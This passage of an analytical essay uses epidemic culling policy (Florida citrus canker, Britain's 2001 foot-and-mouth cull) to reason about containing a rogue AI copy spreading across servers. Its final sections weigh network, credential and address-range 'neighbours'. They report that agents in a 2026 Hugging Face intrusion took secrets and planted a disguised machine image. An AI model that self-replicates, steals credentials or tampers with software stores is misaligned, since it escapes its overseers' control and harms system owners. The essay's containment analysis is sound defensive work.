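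The six-step ring is much wider than the infection's one-step reach. The results probably differ because people in Maharaj and Kleczkowski's model can see infections immediately. If infections stay hidden for a while, the ring has to match the distance the disease has covered by the time of treatment, which can be several jumps.

Long-range links can make a ring not worth its cost. Kleczkowski and colleagues added random long-range links to their grid and set the cost of treatment at 1.25 times the cost of a case. A ring was still the best policy with four of these links per hundred individuals, but with six, it was cheaper to do nothing. When treatment and illness cost the same, a ring remained the best choice, but with five or more links per hundred it meant treating over half the population. Starting with 400 infected individuals instead of 40 also narrowed the range of costs for which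 a ring made sense, which suggests that a ring suits outbreaks that officials catch early.

If anyone can infect anyone, neighbourhoods no longer matter, and the best policy is to treat everyone if treatment costs no more than illness and no one if it costs more. These simulations were not about computers, but the result is worrying for them because a stolen password works from any distance.

*Modelling control of epidemics spreading by long-range interactions* sounds more optimistic, because purely local control could eradicate a disease in its simulations despite long-range jumps and hidden infections. The two findings are compatible, since a ring can stop an outbreak and still cost more than the outbreak would have.

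### Florida's citrus trees

Florida tried a very wide ring against citrus canker, a bacterial disease that causes brown lesions on leaves and fruit. The disease weakens trees and can make them drop up to half their fruit, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). Wind and rain spread the bacteria, and people can carry them much farther.

In the late 1980s, Florida began destroying every citrus tree within 125 feet (38 metres) of one infected with citrus canker, a bacterial disease. EPPO, a plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, traces this radius to Argentine data suggesting that the bacteria travel up to 32 metres in rainstorms. Officials declared canker eradicated in 1994, but a year later it turned up near Miami's airport and kept spreading despite the 38-metre rule. Inspectors also found it in west central Florida. The National Research Council's *Strategic Planning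 for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010) reports that this strain was genetically identical to one from the 1980s, so the earlier campaign had apparently missed some of it.

Researchers then measured how far the disease was actually spreading. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 3* (2004), they studied five areas of suburban Miami and calculated the distance from each newly diseased tree to every earlier infected tree. The maximum distances of spread ranged from 12 to 3,474 metres. A group of scientists, regulators and growers looked at these results and chose a radius of 1,900 feet (579 metres).

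The measurements had no obvious cut-off, so the group had to decide how much spread it was willing to leave outside the ring. A wide ring was also more convenient. Florida Trend, a business magazine, points out that it required fewer inspectors, because removed trees don't need reinspection. The new rule required the removal of every citrus tree on about 260 acres around a single infected tree, roughly 230 times the area of the old ring.

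That may have been far too wide. *Risk‐based management of invading plant disease* simulates canker in a Miami landscape and finds that the best fixed radius is only 31 metres, even smaller than the one that had failed. However, the simulation assumes that inspectors survey every 90 days and never miss a tree with symptoms. Real inspectors do miss some, so they would probably need a wider ring. Still, the result suggests that the radius shouldn't be based only on how far a disease can travel, because most of the trees at that distance are healthy.

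The programme destroyed more than 11 million residential and commercial trees and more than 5 million nursery trees, according to University of Florida's *Citrus Canker*. In August 2005, five months before the programme ended, the Los Angeles Times reported only about 5.4 million commercial and nursery trees and nearly 800,000 garden trees. Crews were removing about 120,000 trees a week around then, far too few to explain the gap, so the exact total is uncertain. State and federal spending since 1995 had reached about $500 million.

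Some economists still thought the programme was worthwhile. In March 2005, the University of Florida's *New UF/IFAS study says benefits of state citrus canker eradication program outweigh* (2005) put the benefits at eight times the costs. But it compared the programme with a Florida in which canker became widespread, so it appears to have assumed that eradication would work.

Hurricanes soon made that assumption untenable. Three hurricanes and a tropical storm crossed Florida in 2004 and started new infections far from the known ones. When Hurricane Wilma arrived in October 2005, crews still had to clear 32,000 of the 80,000 affected acres of commercial citrus. After Wilma, officials estimated that the 1,900-foot rule would require destroying another 168,000 to 220,000 acres. The Scientist's *Pathogens put squeeze on Florida citrus industry* gives this as roughly a third of the state's citrus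 acreage, at a cost of $1.7 billion.

The US Department of Agriculture gave up on eradication in January 2006, after a panel of experts concluded that canker was too widespread. Growers had come to agree. The president of their largest organisation said in a press report kept by the University of Florida that "the eradication program was more of a threat to the industry than canker".

This fits Kleczkowski and colleagues' model well. The hurricanes added long-range spread and many new starting points, both of which make a ring less attractive. Felling a tree also costs at least as much as leaving it with a disease it may survive. But their paper uses canker as one of its examples, so Florida isn't independent confirmation of the model.

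Florida's experience also doesn't show how a wide ring would perform if crews completed it quickly. In 1998, homeowners who objected to losing healthy trees won a court order that stopped removals, and the disease spread to new areas during the moratorium that followed. The ring was still only 38 metres wide. More lawsuits delayed removals in Broward County in 2002. The models leave out this kind of resistance. It weakens the case for erring on the side of a larger cull, because removing more healthy trees gives more people a reason to sue.

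It may also have been too late for a ring of any size to work. According to Florida Trend, Tim Gottwald, the scientist whose research was the basis for the 1,900-foot rule, had already concluded that canker was too widespread to eradicate. He told the industry this, but it still obtained $175 million in government funding to try.

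## The 2001 British foot-and-mouth cull and the dispute over it

Officials recorded Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in unusual detail, including which farms were infected, which lost healthy animals as a precaution, and when. Vets and mathematical modellers still disagree about whether the *contiguous cull*, the killing of livestock on farms bordering an infected one, did any good. Anyone who shut down healthy servers around a rogue AI copy would probably face the same argument, because critics could say that the outbreak was ending anyway.

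### From the first case to the last

On 19 February 2001, a vet at an abattoir in Essex reported suspected foot-and-mouth disease in 27 sows, and a laboratory confirmed it the next day. In *The Challenge of FMD Control in the 2001 UK FMD Epidemic*, Mansley, a government vet, traces the epidemic to a farm near Newcastle, 400 kilometres to the north, where pigs had access to unprocessed waste food. The wind probably carried the virus to sheep on a farm 5 kilometres away. On 13 February that farm sent sheep to market, where a dealer mixed ten of them with 174 others. Mansley reports that the movements of this one group took the infection to as many as 79 premises before anyone diagnosed a case. Foot-and-mouth is often mild in adult sheep, so farmers and vets can easily miss it.

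According to *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002), by Britain's National Audit Office, at least 57 farms were already infected on 20 February. The agriculture ministry restricted movements around the first cases, and on 23 February it banned moving susceptible livestock anywhere in Great Britain. Another 62 farms probably caught the disease in the three days before the ban. One of the government's academic advisers later estimated that an immediate national ban would have made the epidemic a third to a half smaller, though the estimate came from a model still under development.

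After the ban, the disease spread mostly between farms less than 3 kilometres apart. On 15 March the government announced that it would kill sheep, goats and pigs within 3 kilometres of infected premises in parts of Cumbria and south-west Scotland. This *3 km cull* began around 22 March and covered about 700,000 sheep on 2,000 farms. It was meant to remove infections that had been spreading unnoticed since the February sheep sales.

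On 21 March a group of modellers met and concluded that the epidemic was out of control. Kahn (2009) recounts in *Modeling disease spread* that they expected thousands more cases and thought the peak might not come until early May. Two days later the government announced a new rule that vets were to kill livestock on infected premises within 24 hours of a report of disease, and on neighbouring farms within 48 hours.

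Sources disagree about when the contiguous cull began. The National Audit Office and a 2009 study of the cull by Tildesley and colleagues give 27 March. Donaldson's *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (2016) gives 29 March, and Mansley gives 26 March. The cull started gradually. The ministry had prioritised slaughter on farms next to infected pig farms from 5 March, and vets often missed the deadline after the official start. The Independent's *Missed warnings and panic spending* reports that before 27 March they cleared only 5% of neighbouring herds within two days, and afterwards 34%. The share of infected premises cleared within 24 hours rose from 14% to 51%.

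Resistance grew quickly. A group of vets in Devon wrote to the government denouncing the killing of healthy cattle and warning that the county was close to "civil war". In late April people there found a live calf under a pile of slaughtered animals, and the public demanded that the government spare it. From 26 April cattle on neighbouring farms could escape the cull if they showed no signs of disease and the farm had good biosecurity precautions, such as disinfecting vehicles and boots. On 24 May the ministry replaced the 3 km cull in Cumbria with blood tests.

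The disease then spread to nearly 400 more farms between May and September, in scattered outbreaks whose source vets often couldn't identify. In late July the government began setting up zones where police patrolled and vehicles had to be disinfected. The last case, in Cumbria, was confirmed on 30 September.

### How many farms and animals were killed

Vets diagnosed the disease on 2,026 farms, the *infected premises*. Tildesley and colleagues count another 250 farms culled on suspicion of disease and 8,570 culled preemptively. Infected premises made up only 18.6% of the farms culled for disease control. Officials judged about 5,300 of the preemptively culled farms to be at risk, either as neighbours of infected premises or as *dangerous contacts*. Dangerous contacts were farms that vets believed had been exposed through a vehicle, a person or an animal. Most of the remaining 3,260 preemptively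 culled farms were in the 3 km cull.

The exact number of farms culled as neighbours is unclear. Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, count 3,619, while Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007), in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, count about 3,103. Officials could record the same farm as either a neighbour or a dangerous contact, and the database often held several entries for one farm.

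Published totals for animals vary much more, mainly because some include *welfare culls*. The movement ban left many healthy animals without food or space, and the government paid farmers to have them slaughtered. These animals weren't killed to stop the disease, although many would have lived without the ban.

| | Disease control | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 3.5 million | 1.8 million |
| Cattle | 592,000 | 166,000 |
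| Pigs | 143,000 | 306,000 |
| Total | About 4.2 million | About 2.3 million |

The two columns add up to 6.5 million, the figure Donaldson uses. *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor, 2006) puts the toll at about ten million. The gap is probably due to young lambs and calves, which often went unrecorded when they died with their mothers. The contiguous cull, which none of these totals measures separately, killed about 1.2 million animals, according to The Independent.

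### The case for the cull

The modellers argued that a farm might already have infected its neighbours by the time vets diagnosed the disease there. They said killing the neighbours' herds would remove these undetected infections and leave fewer animals nearby to infect.

Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London built the model that, in Donaldson's account, drove the policy. A second group, which included Matt Keeling, developed a model in which the rate at which one farm infects another is

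susceptibility of the healthy farm × infectiousness of the infected farm × K(distance).

The first two terms depend on how many cattle and sheep each farm has, and K is the dispersal kernel, which decreases with distance. In the University of Warwick's *Foot and Mouth Disease*, Keeling's group argues from its simulations that more than three times as many farms would have been affected if vets had killed only the livestock on infected premises.

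That comparison overstates the benefit of the contiguous cull, because the alternative also leaves out the culling of dangerous contacts, which hardly anyone disputes. The 2009 study by Tildesley, Keeling and others is more useful because it keeps the other culls at their 2001 levels and changes only what happens to neighbouring farms. The table gives averages over many simulated epidemics.

| Policy for neighbouring farms | Farms losing livestock | Length in days |
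|---|---|---|
| No contiguous cull | 13,145 | 346 |
| Cull some, choosing those at lowest risk | 11,405 | 234 |
| Cull some, choosing at random | 10,413 | 208 |
| Cull some, choosing those at highest risk | 9,287 | 191 |
| Cull all | 9,223 | 195 |
| Cull every farm within 0.8 km instead | 11,125 | 137 |

By the same measure, Britain lost 10,598 farms in the real epidemic, which lasted 220 days. In these simulations, the contiguous cull as carried out saved roughly 2,500 farms, and a complete one would have saved almost 4,000. The fixed 0.8-kilometre ring resulted in more lost farms than a complete contiguous cull but ended the epidemic about two months sooner, so which policy looks better depends partly on how much a country values reopening its countryside and export markets.

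Without a contiguous cull, between 9,499 and 16,188 farms were lost in 95% of simulated epidemics. With a complete cull, the range was 7,525 to 11,040. Because the ranges overlap, no one can tell from a single epidemic's outcome which policy was better, even if the model is right.

The simulations also suggest that faster slaughter couldn't have replaced the contiguous cull. If vets had always met the 24-hour target for infected premises and the 48-hour target for other at-risk farms, but had spared the neighbours, the average loss would have fallen only from 13,145 farms to 11,894. Also culling all the neighbours would have cut it to 7,468.

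The benefit of culling neighbouring farms depended heavily on where an outbreak began. In simulations by Tildesley and colleagues, culling randomly chosen neighbours reduced the average loss from 9,207 farms to 6,018 when the outbreak started in Cumbria, which has many livestock farms close together. In Devon it cut the loss by more than half, from 1,029 to 469. In Surrey, where livestock are sparse, it raised the loss from 30 farms to 32, a tiny waste compared with the possible losses in Cumbria. For the same reason, culling too many farms is safer than culling too few when a disease spreads easily.

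### The case against it

Donaldson ran the Pirbright laboratory, which tested samples during the epidemic, and sat on the scientific group that advised the government. He accepted the 24-hour rule because earlier outbreaks had shown that killing infected herds quickly works, but he strongly opposed the automatic slaughter of animals on neighbouring farms.

Donaldson's main objections were biological. He argued that the Imperial model ignored which species each farm kept. Pigs with foot-and-mouth can breathe out up to 3,000 times as much virus as other livestock, while cattle and sheep catch the disease from very small airborne doses. A cattle farm downwind of infected pigs is therefore in much more danger than a pig farm next to a few infected sheep. He said the model also assumed that a whole herd became infected at once and gave off virus at the maximum rate until it was culled.

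In *Destructive tension*, Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues (2011) add that the models used data from dissimilar epidemics and inaccurate livestock population figures. Kitching and colleagues call the models "unvalidated predictive models" and regard the episode as an abuse of modelling.

The critics' most damaging argument is that the spread was already under control when the contiguous cull began. Mansley and colleagues conclude that slaughter on infected premises and the movement ban had achieved this seven days earlier. Donaldson puts the peak of new infections at 16 March in Dumfries and Galloway, in south-west Scotland, and at 21 March for the country as a whole, the same day the modellers declared the epidemic out of control.

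Confirmed cases peaked a little later. Mansley's figures show them rising steeply until 27 March, staying at 40 to 50 a day for about a week, and then falling. Because cases were confirmed several days after infection, Mansley subtracts an incubation period of five days and puts the peak of infection on 22 March.

A study by researchers outside the original dispute found the same peak. Shanafelt, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, place it on 21 March. They describe their data as notifications of infected premises, but their series begins in early February, about two weeks before anyone reported the disease, so the dates are probably estimates of when each farm became infected. They also found that the epidemic had been slowing for some time. They fitted the equation

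new cases per day = r × C^p,

where C is the number of cases so far and r sets the pace. If p is 1, growth is exponential. Their estimate of p was about 0.6, which means that whenever total cases grew tenfold, the growth rate per existing case fell by about 60%. This was visible in the first 20 to 30 days of data, well before the contiguous cull.

Critics also point to north Cumbria, where officials didn't carry out the contiguous cull. The area had about 700 infected premises. According to Mansley, half of the farms the cull would have covered kept their livestock, yet cases rose and fell just as they did in the rest of the country.

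### What the timing can show

Sources disagree about when the contiguous cull began, but new infections peaked before any of the dates they give. This is strong evidence against the claim that the epidemic would have kept growing without the cull. R is about 1 when new infections stop rising, so earlier measures had already brought it down that far.

The cull may still have been useful, because an epidemic that has stopped growing can still do a lot of damage. Suppose 300 farms are infected at the peak. If R then stays at 0.95, they lead to 5,700 further cases, but if R falls to 0.7, they lead to only 700. These values of R are invented, but they show why the number of farms the cull saved can't be worked out from the date of the peak alone. That estimate requires knowing what R would have been in April without the cull.

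Other changes in late March make the contiguous cull's effect very hard to work out. Many more vets were at work, and infected herds were being killed faster. The 3 km cull had just begun, and from 24 March vets could slaughter herds on suspicion. Any of these changes could have helped bring cases down in April. Shanafelt and colleagues credit both the movement bans and the culls with slowing the epidemic, but the contiguous cull can't have caused any slowdown before it started.

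The cull could also have made infections appear to peak earlier than they did. If a farm caught the disease on 24 March and vets killed its herd on 28 March, before any animal looked ill, the farm might never have been recorded as infected. Recorded infections for the days just before the cull would then be too low. This effect was probably small. If a few per cent of culled farms were infected, the first thousand preemptive culls would have hidden only a few dozen infections, when 40 to 50 farms a day were catching the disease. That might shift the apparent peak by a day or so, but is unlikely to shift it by a week.

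North Cumbria is a weaker comparison than it seems. The contiguous cull didn't apply there, but the 3 km cull was under way, so many farms near infected premises still lost their sheep. Two epidemics can also rise and fall together while one is much larger. Cumbria had almost half of the roughly 1,600 cases confirmed up to late May, and supporters of the cull could blame some of them on not killing neighbouring herds. Critics could reply that the county was hit early and has a lot of livestock. Neither side can point to a similar area where officials left neighbouring farms entirely alone. The delayed rings in Guinea's Ebola trial provided roughly that kind of comparison.

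Explanations of how the epidemic ended need the same caution. Mansley and colleagues credit the movement and disinfection rules introduced in late July. That is plausible, since vets often blamed contaminated people and vehicles for the late outbreaks. But the evidence is again mostly that cases fell after a new policy began, and the critics reject that kind of evidence when it favours the contiguous cull.

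### How much the later simulations settle

The 2009 simulations address some of the objections to the 2001 models. They include the number of cattle and sheep on each farm, and they use estimates from the epidemic of how susceptible and how infectious each species is. They leave out pigs, but that probably matters little, because Chis Ster and Ferguson found that the disease was diagnosed on only ten pig-only farms, fewer than 1% of all infected premises.

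The model still treats the farm as the smallest unit. How infectious an infected farm is depends partly on how many animals it has, but not on how many are ill on a given day. Chis Ster and Ferguson state that they make the same simplification in their own model, where every animal on a farm becomes infectious at the same time, by default one day after the virus arrives.

The assumption that a whole farm is highly infectious from the second day probably favours the cull, because it means more of the spread happens before anyone can see the disease, which makes killing the neighbours' herds look more necessary. On a real farm, the virus may infect a few animals first and take days to reach the rest, so the farm gives off most of its virus around the time the farmer notices something wrong. Killing reported herds within 24 hours would then prevent much of the spread. In Fraser and colleagues'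 terms, the assumption raises θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms.

Tildesley and colleagues also had to estimate which farms in their simulations shared a boundary, because census records gave each farm a single location, usually the farmhouse. Many British farms consist of several separate pieces of land, so the simulated cull may include some farms that weren't neighbours and miss others that were.

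The 2008 study tested a closely related model against the records, farm by farm. For 92% of farms, the model correctly predicted whether they would report the disease, be culled or escape both, but most farms in Britain were never affected and so were easy to get right. It identified only 5% to 15% of the farms that did report the disease. Tildesley and colleagues point out that two runs of the same model match each other about as poorly, because chance plays such a large part in which farm is infected next. That is a reasonable defence of the model as a description of the epidemic in general.

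The researchers fitted the model to an epidemic in which the contiguous cull took place, then ran the simulation without it. A model can match the real epidemic closely and still attribute to the cull a reduction in cases that came from faster slaughter. The 2009 study also isn't fully independent of the original model, since Keeling and his colleague Mark Woolhouse worked on both.

Chis Ster and Ferguson's results give some evidence that the movement ban worked, but they don't show whether the cull did. In their best-fitting models, infection spread over shorter distances after 23 February, as expected if the ban had stopped the long-distance trade in infected sheep. They also looked for a change at the end of March, when the 24/48-hour rule came in, but the estimated infectiousness of farms didn't fall and, if anything, rose slightly. This isn't evidence against the cull, because their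 model takes the date on which each herd was killed as given. A cull works by shortening the time that farms are infectious and by removing susceptible herds, not by making an infected farm less infectious on any particular day.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on how easily the disease could still spread in late March. In Tildesley and colleagues' simulations, when transmission is low, culling neighbouring farms only adds to losses, but above a certain rate the best policy is to cull all of them. The modellers' estimates for 2001 are above that threshold. If the critics are right that the older measures had pushed R well below 1, actual transmission may have been below the threshold by the time the cull began.

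### Hidden infections and veterinary judgement

For the 3 km cull, blood tests provide more direct evidence. Mansley reports tests on 115 of the culled sheep flocks, two of which showed signs of past infection. In one of the two, a single sheep out of 32 was weakly positive, which may be why the 2011 paper counts only one infected flock. If the sample was representative, about 35 of the 2,000 farms in the 3 km cull had been infected, though with a sample this small the true rate could have been as high as about 6%. The cull was meant to find old, unnoticed infections in sheep, and there seem to have been few of them.

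These tests are weaker evidence about the contiguous cull, which was aimed at farms infected within the past few days. Animals need roughly a week to produce detectable antibodies, so a herd killed soon after infection could test negative. The best evidence on preemptive culls in general is still two later statistical studies, cited by Tildesley and colleagues, which estimate that only a few per cent of those culled were infected.

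Even if only 3% of the 8,570 farms were infected, the culls removed about 260 infected farms, equal to more than a tenth of all the infected premises in the epidemic. In that case, they also killed the livestock on about 8,300 uninfected farms.

Tildesley and colleagues argue that the infection rate was low partly because officials chose the wrong farms. Preemptive culls fell mainly on small sheep farms and on the sheep of mixed farms, although cattle farms were at higher risk by then. They estimate that this poor targeting led to the loss of an extra 1,000 to 2,000 farms and prolonged the epidemic by up to a month. They see the low infection rate as a reason to cull more carefully, while the critics see it as a reason to leave the decision to the vet who visits the farm.

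Some evidence supports the critics' position. An experienced vet can ask whether the neighbouring cattle were indoors, which way the wind was blowing and whether the two farmers share a tractor. In north Cumbria, the livestock on half of the neighbouring farms survived, and an automatic cull would have killed all of those animals. Mansley also cites work led by Nick Honhold, another of the critics, which found that the time between an animal's first lesion and the slaughter of its herd was a good predictor of how fast the disease spread. This suggests that scarce vets may have done more good by finding and killing infected herds quickly.

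The modellers rated veterinary judgement much lower. In their model, a parameter called f describes how well vets trace infection. When two farms are so far apart that distance offers no clue, vets have a 1 − f chance of identifying a farm that really has been infected. The 2009 study estimated f at 0.84 to 0.90 from the tracing records, so vets would find only 10% to 16% of such farms. Tracing that poor helps explain why an automatic cull does well in the simulations. But the records come from an epidemic that had too few vets in its first weeks, and a better-staffed service might have traced many more infected farms.

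Better tracing wouldn't necessarily have made the contiguous cull pointless. Tildesley and colleagues also simulated a Cumbrian outbreak in which vets traced contacts far more successfully than in 2001, culling five dangerous contacts for every infected farm. Under the best policy, vets still culled about three neighbouring farms per infected farm, down from more than five without tracing.

The critics also have good evidence about distance but claim slightly too much from it. Mansley cites an analysis of Cumbria in which more than half of infections came from over 1.5 kilometres away, and infers that a contiguous cull was unlikely to stop the epidemic. The cull probably couldn't have stopped it alone, but it could have done so in combination with other measures. If those measures had left R at 1.2 and the cull had prevented a quarter of the remaining transmission, R would have fallen to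 0.9 and the epidemic would have shrunk.

Some herds may have been culled unnecessarily because a neighbouring farm was wrongly diagnosed. From late March, vets could confirm a case from clinical signs without waiting for laboratory results. According to the 2008 study, laboratories tested samples from 1,720 premises recorded as infected and found evidence of the virus in only 1,320 (76.7%). A negative sample doesn't prove that a farm was healthy, but foot-and-mouth in sheep is easily confused with other diseases.

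The contiguous cull probably prevented some infections, especially in areas with many livestock farms. But the evidence that it reversed the epidemic's growth is weak, and the estimate of thousands of farms saved depends on assumptions that tend to favour culling. The evidence for the movement ban and the rapid slaughter of infected herds is much stronger, and even Donaldson accepted both measures.

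### Policy since 2001

Britain came close to vaccinating in 2001. Donaldson recalls that the scientific group unanimously supported vaccinating 200,000 cattle in Cumbria before they went out to spring pasture, and letting them live afterwards. The farmers' union and the food industry objected, and the government dropped the plan. When an MP asked in 2003 whether the contiguous cull policy would change, the minister began by saying that every outbreak is different (Hansard, 2003).

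The government's foot-and-mouth control strategy for Great Britain still starts with a movement ban and the slaughter of dangerous contacts and animals on infected premises. But emergency vaccination is now an option from the start of an outbreak, and culling herds on neighbouring farms is no longer automatic. Ministers can still order such culls, and the Animal Health Act 2002 widened their power in England and Wales to order the slaughter of animals that are neither infected nor known to have been exposed.

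The new approach had an early test in 2007, when the virus escaped from the Pirbright site and infected farms in Surrey. Officials banned movements, killed infected herds and dangerous contacts, and kept vaccination teams on standby without using them. The outbreak ended after eight farms were infected. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for what would happen in Cumbria, because in the simulations culling animals on neighbouring farms made almost no difference in Surrey.

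A more recent dispute in France is over killing healthy animals in infected herds, rather than on neighbouring farms. Lumpy skin disease, a viral cattle disease spread mainly by biting insects, reached France in June 2025. The government ordered that every herd with a confirmed case be slaughtered, and it vaccinated cattle within 50 kilometres. In December, farmers in the south-western department of Ariège blockaded a farm to save a herd of about 200 cattle, and police used tear gas to clear the way for the vets. Two farmers' unions, the Confédération paysanne and the Coordination rurale, wanted to kill only the sick animals and vaccinate more widely. Officials replied that infected cattle can look healthy for weeks.

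The French government then greatly expanded vaccination in the south-west but kept the whole-herd rule. This combination makes sense if the vaccine takes weeks to protect cattle and some of the herd is already infected. It also recreates the problem of 2001, because if cases fall while officials are both culling and vaccinating, no one can tell from the fall whether the healthy cattle had to die.

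## Which servers and accounts count as neighbours of a rogue copy

A vet can draw a ring on a map because foot-and-mouth spreads mostly between nearby farms once livestock stop moving. Physical distance is much less useful for working out where a rogue copy could spread. Two servers in the same rack may belong to different customers and have no way to exchange data, while one administrator's password may give access to servers on three continents. Devices in one home or office can often reach each other, but that is because they share a network.

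Distance therefore has to mean the number of steps a copy would need to get from one host to another. Several kinds of link could count as a step. Apparently no one has published a measurement of how well each kind predicts where a rogue copy has gone, so most of the comparison below is inferred from how networks work.

### Links that a copy could follow

The broadest link is *network reach*, meaning that one host can open a connection to another. Firewall rules show which connections are possible, and flow logs show which ones took place. The servers' owner usually holds both, though a cloud provider may keep the logs and delete them after a few weeks. In many company networks most machines can reach most others, so a ring based on possible connections can be far too wide. Using only logged connections can make the ring too narrow, because the logs can miss indirect links. If one compromised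 host leaves a file on a public website and another collects it, each log shows only a visit to a popular site. Indirect links of this kind undermined the rings in Shahzamal's simulations.

Shared passwords and keys identify neighbours more precisely. When investigators find a key on a compromised host, they can list the systems it opens as neighbours before anything suspicious happens there. The organisation that checks the key holds the login records, which show where someone has used it. But a login with a stolen key looks like a login by its owner. It can also be hard to establish which keys a copy has taken. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the victim's own report by the IT company noze, says that after the July break-in a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered once they had decoded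 the agents' traffic.

Hosts can also be neighbours because they run the same vulnerable software, wherever they are. Hall (2006), in *Thwarting Network Stealth Worms in Computer Networks through Biological Epidemiology*, used this idea to build a defence against worms, which are programs that copy themselves between computers. The system compares infected machines to find what they have in common, then isolates them along with a preemptive ring of other machines that share the same vulnerable characteristics. Hall calls this "advanced quarantine" and reports that it greatly improved the survival of hosts under attack, mostly in simulations.

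The records for such a ring are software inventories and lists of which servers started from which *machine image*, a template for a server's disk. Server owners hold the inventories, which are often out of date, and whoever runs the image store can see who downloaded each image. A vulnerable server may also be behind a firewall that keeps every copy out. A more serious problem is that Hall's method relies on finding a common weakness. The Code Red worm, which infected 359,000 hosts in 14 hours in July 2001, always used the same one, but a rogue copy that chose a different way into each host would leave infected machines with little in common.

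A tampered image would be easier to trace. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, its agents put an image of their own under a trusted name in an internal software store. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. If any had, they would all have been neighbours, and investigators could have identified them from the store's download records.

Payment and identity records matter most if a copy rents servers instead of breaking into them. Two rented servers may never exchange data but still share a payment card, an email address or a phone number. Each provider holds these details for its own customers, while card companies may see the same card used at several providers. A stolen card can be badly misleading because it leads to the victim's own accounts. Resellers can also create false links, since one reseller may rent thousands of servers for unrelated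 customers.

Sharing a provider with a rogue copy is the easiest link to establish and usually the least informative. Public registries show which company holds an internet address, but a large provider has huge numbers of unrelated customers. The link becomes important if the copy has entered the provider's own management systems or gets its inference from that provider.

Within one provider or company, a ring can be much smaller. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt suspicious activity at progressively wider levels, from a single request to a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product also blocks the credentials an agent needs, which would stop the agent from using them elsewhere. A copy with its own weights could still run, but it could have fewer systems to move to.

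### Bad neighbourhoods on the internet

Numerically close internet addresses are the nearest equivalent to farms that share a fence. Organisations receive addresses in blocks, and a common size is 256 addresses that differ only in their last number. The registries that record these blocks are public, so anyone can draw a ring of nearby addresses without a provider's help.

Collins, Shimeall and colleagues (2007) studied whether such a ring would contain many other compromised hosts. In *Using Uncleanliness to Predict Future Botnet Addresses*, they combined records of spam, phishing, network scanning and botnets. They found that compromised hosts clustered in particular networks, and that those networks went on containing compromised hosts for long periods. Botnet activity in a network predicted spam and scanning from it, but phishing seemed unrelated to the other three.

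Moura's 2013 thesis, *Internet Bad Neighborhoods*, found that spam sources were even more concentrated. Of 42,201 internet service providers, 20 accounted for almost half of all the addresses that sent spam, and at one provider 62% of addresses sent it. Neighbourhoods were also more predictable than individual addresses. In one week, nearly half of the attacking addresses hit a given target only once, while up to 90% of the bad neighbourhoods attacked it again.

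Some worms did target nearby addresses more often, but a simpler explanation for the clustering is that the same administrators look after a whole block of addresses, and some administrators are careless. Nearby addresses then tend to be compromised together without infecting each other. The reason hardly matters to an investigator deciding where to scan, but it matters for a ring meant to block transmission, because removing a healthy host at the next address may not close any route the copy would have used.

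Spam filters already use neighbourhoods in this way. In *Filtering spam from bad neighborhoods*, Van Wanrooij and Pras (2010) used their university's mail server to test a filter that considered whether a message came from a bad neighbourhood. It detected spam about as well as SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, and put little load on the server. Coming from a bad neighbourhood only made a message more suspicious, so mail from an innocent sender there could still get through.

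Some blocklists go further and cover whole networks. UCEPROTECT, a blocklist for mail servers, has one level for individual addresses, a second for address ranges and a third for every address of a network operator. The people who run UCEPROTECT warn that the third level will probably block innocent users. The DROP list from Spamhaus, another blocklist publisher, is more selective and contains ranges that Spamhaus believes criminals have hijacked or rented for themselves. Spamhaus treats each of these ranges as the detected infection, so DROP is not really a ring.

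A network neighbourhood can have a much higher rate of compromise than average even though almost all its hosts are healthy. Suppose one address in 1,000 is compromised across the internet, but one in 50 in a particular block. Hosts in that block are 20 times as likely to be compromised, so it makes sense to scan them first. But 98% of them are healthy, which makes shutting down the whole block hard to justify.

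The worst places for spam would also not necessarily be the worst for rogue copies. Moura found that spam came mostly from southern Asia, while phishing sites were concentrated in the United States and other rich countries with many data centres. A copy that carries its own weights needs memory and processing power, so rogue copies could be concentrated in different places from both spam and phishing sites.

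### Tracing links or blocking ranges

Following known links resembles Britain's dangerous-contact rule of 2001, because investigators ask whether a particular key or file has exposed a server. Blocking a whole address range resembles the contiguous cull. Officials can do it immediately without knowing what happened, but it affects many hosts that nobody has a specific reason to suspect.

The range-wide rule has a weaker basis for computers than it had for cattle, because farms that shared a boundary could infect each other across it, while nearby addresses mostly just share an owner or an administrator. But tracing depends on good records, and Tildesley and colleagues estimated that vets in 2001 missed most long-distance infections. Login records should be more complete than a farmer's memory of who visited, unless a copy can delete them.

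In an invented example, shutting down a ring of 200 hosts in nearby address ranges stops 6 compromised hosts and 194 healthy ones. Shutting down a ring of 20 hosts linked by shared credentials stops 5 compromised hosts and 15 healthy ones. *Precision*, the share of hosts in a ring that are compromised, is 3% in the larger ring and 25% in the smaller one. If the larger ring contains all 20 of those hosts, shutting down its other 180 stops one more compromised host and 179 more healthy ones.

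Whether the larger ring is worth the extra shutdowns depends on what the missed copy would do. If a needless shutdown does as much harm as a compromised host, the formula for the average length of a chain, 1/(1 − R), implies that the larger ring is worthwhile only when R is above roughly 0.99. If a compromised host does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.94. If R is above 1, the missed copy could restart the outbreak, so the smaller ring may cause more harm than it prevents.

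Nobody would know these percentages beforehand. Investigators could scan a random sample, but a scan of 20 hosts from the larger ring would find nothing 53% of the time, even if it detected every copy on the hosts it checked. They might then conclude that the ring was clean when it held six compromised hosts. It seems better to shut down the small group with a specific link and keep searching the rest, provided the search is quick.

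### What the Hugging Face incident touched

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of these definitions because the reports show where access spread, although no copies of a model spread with it.

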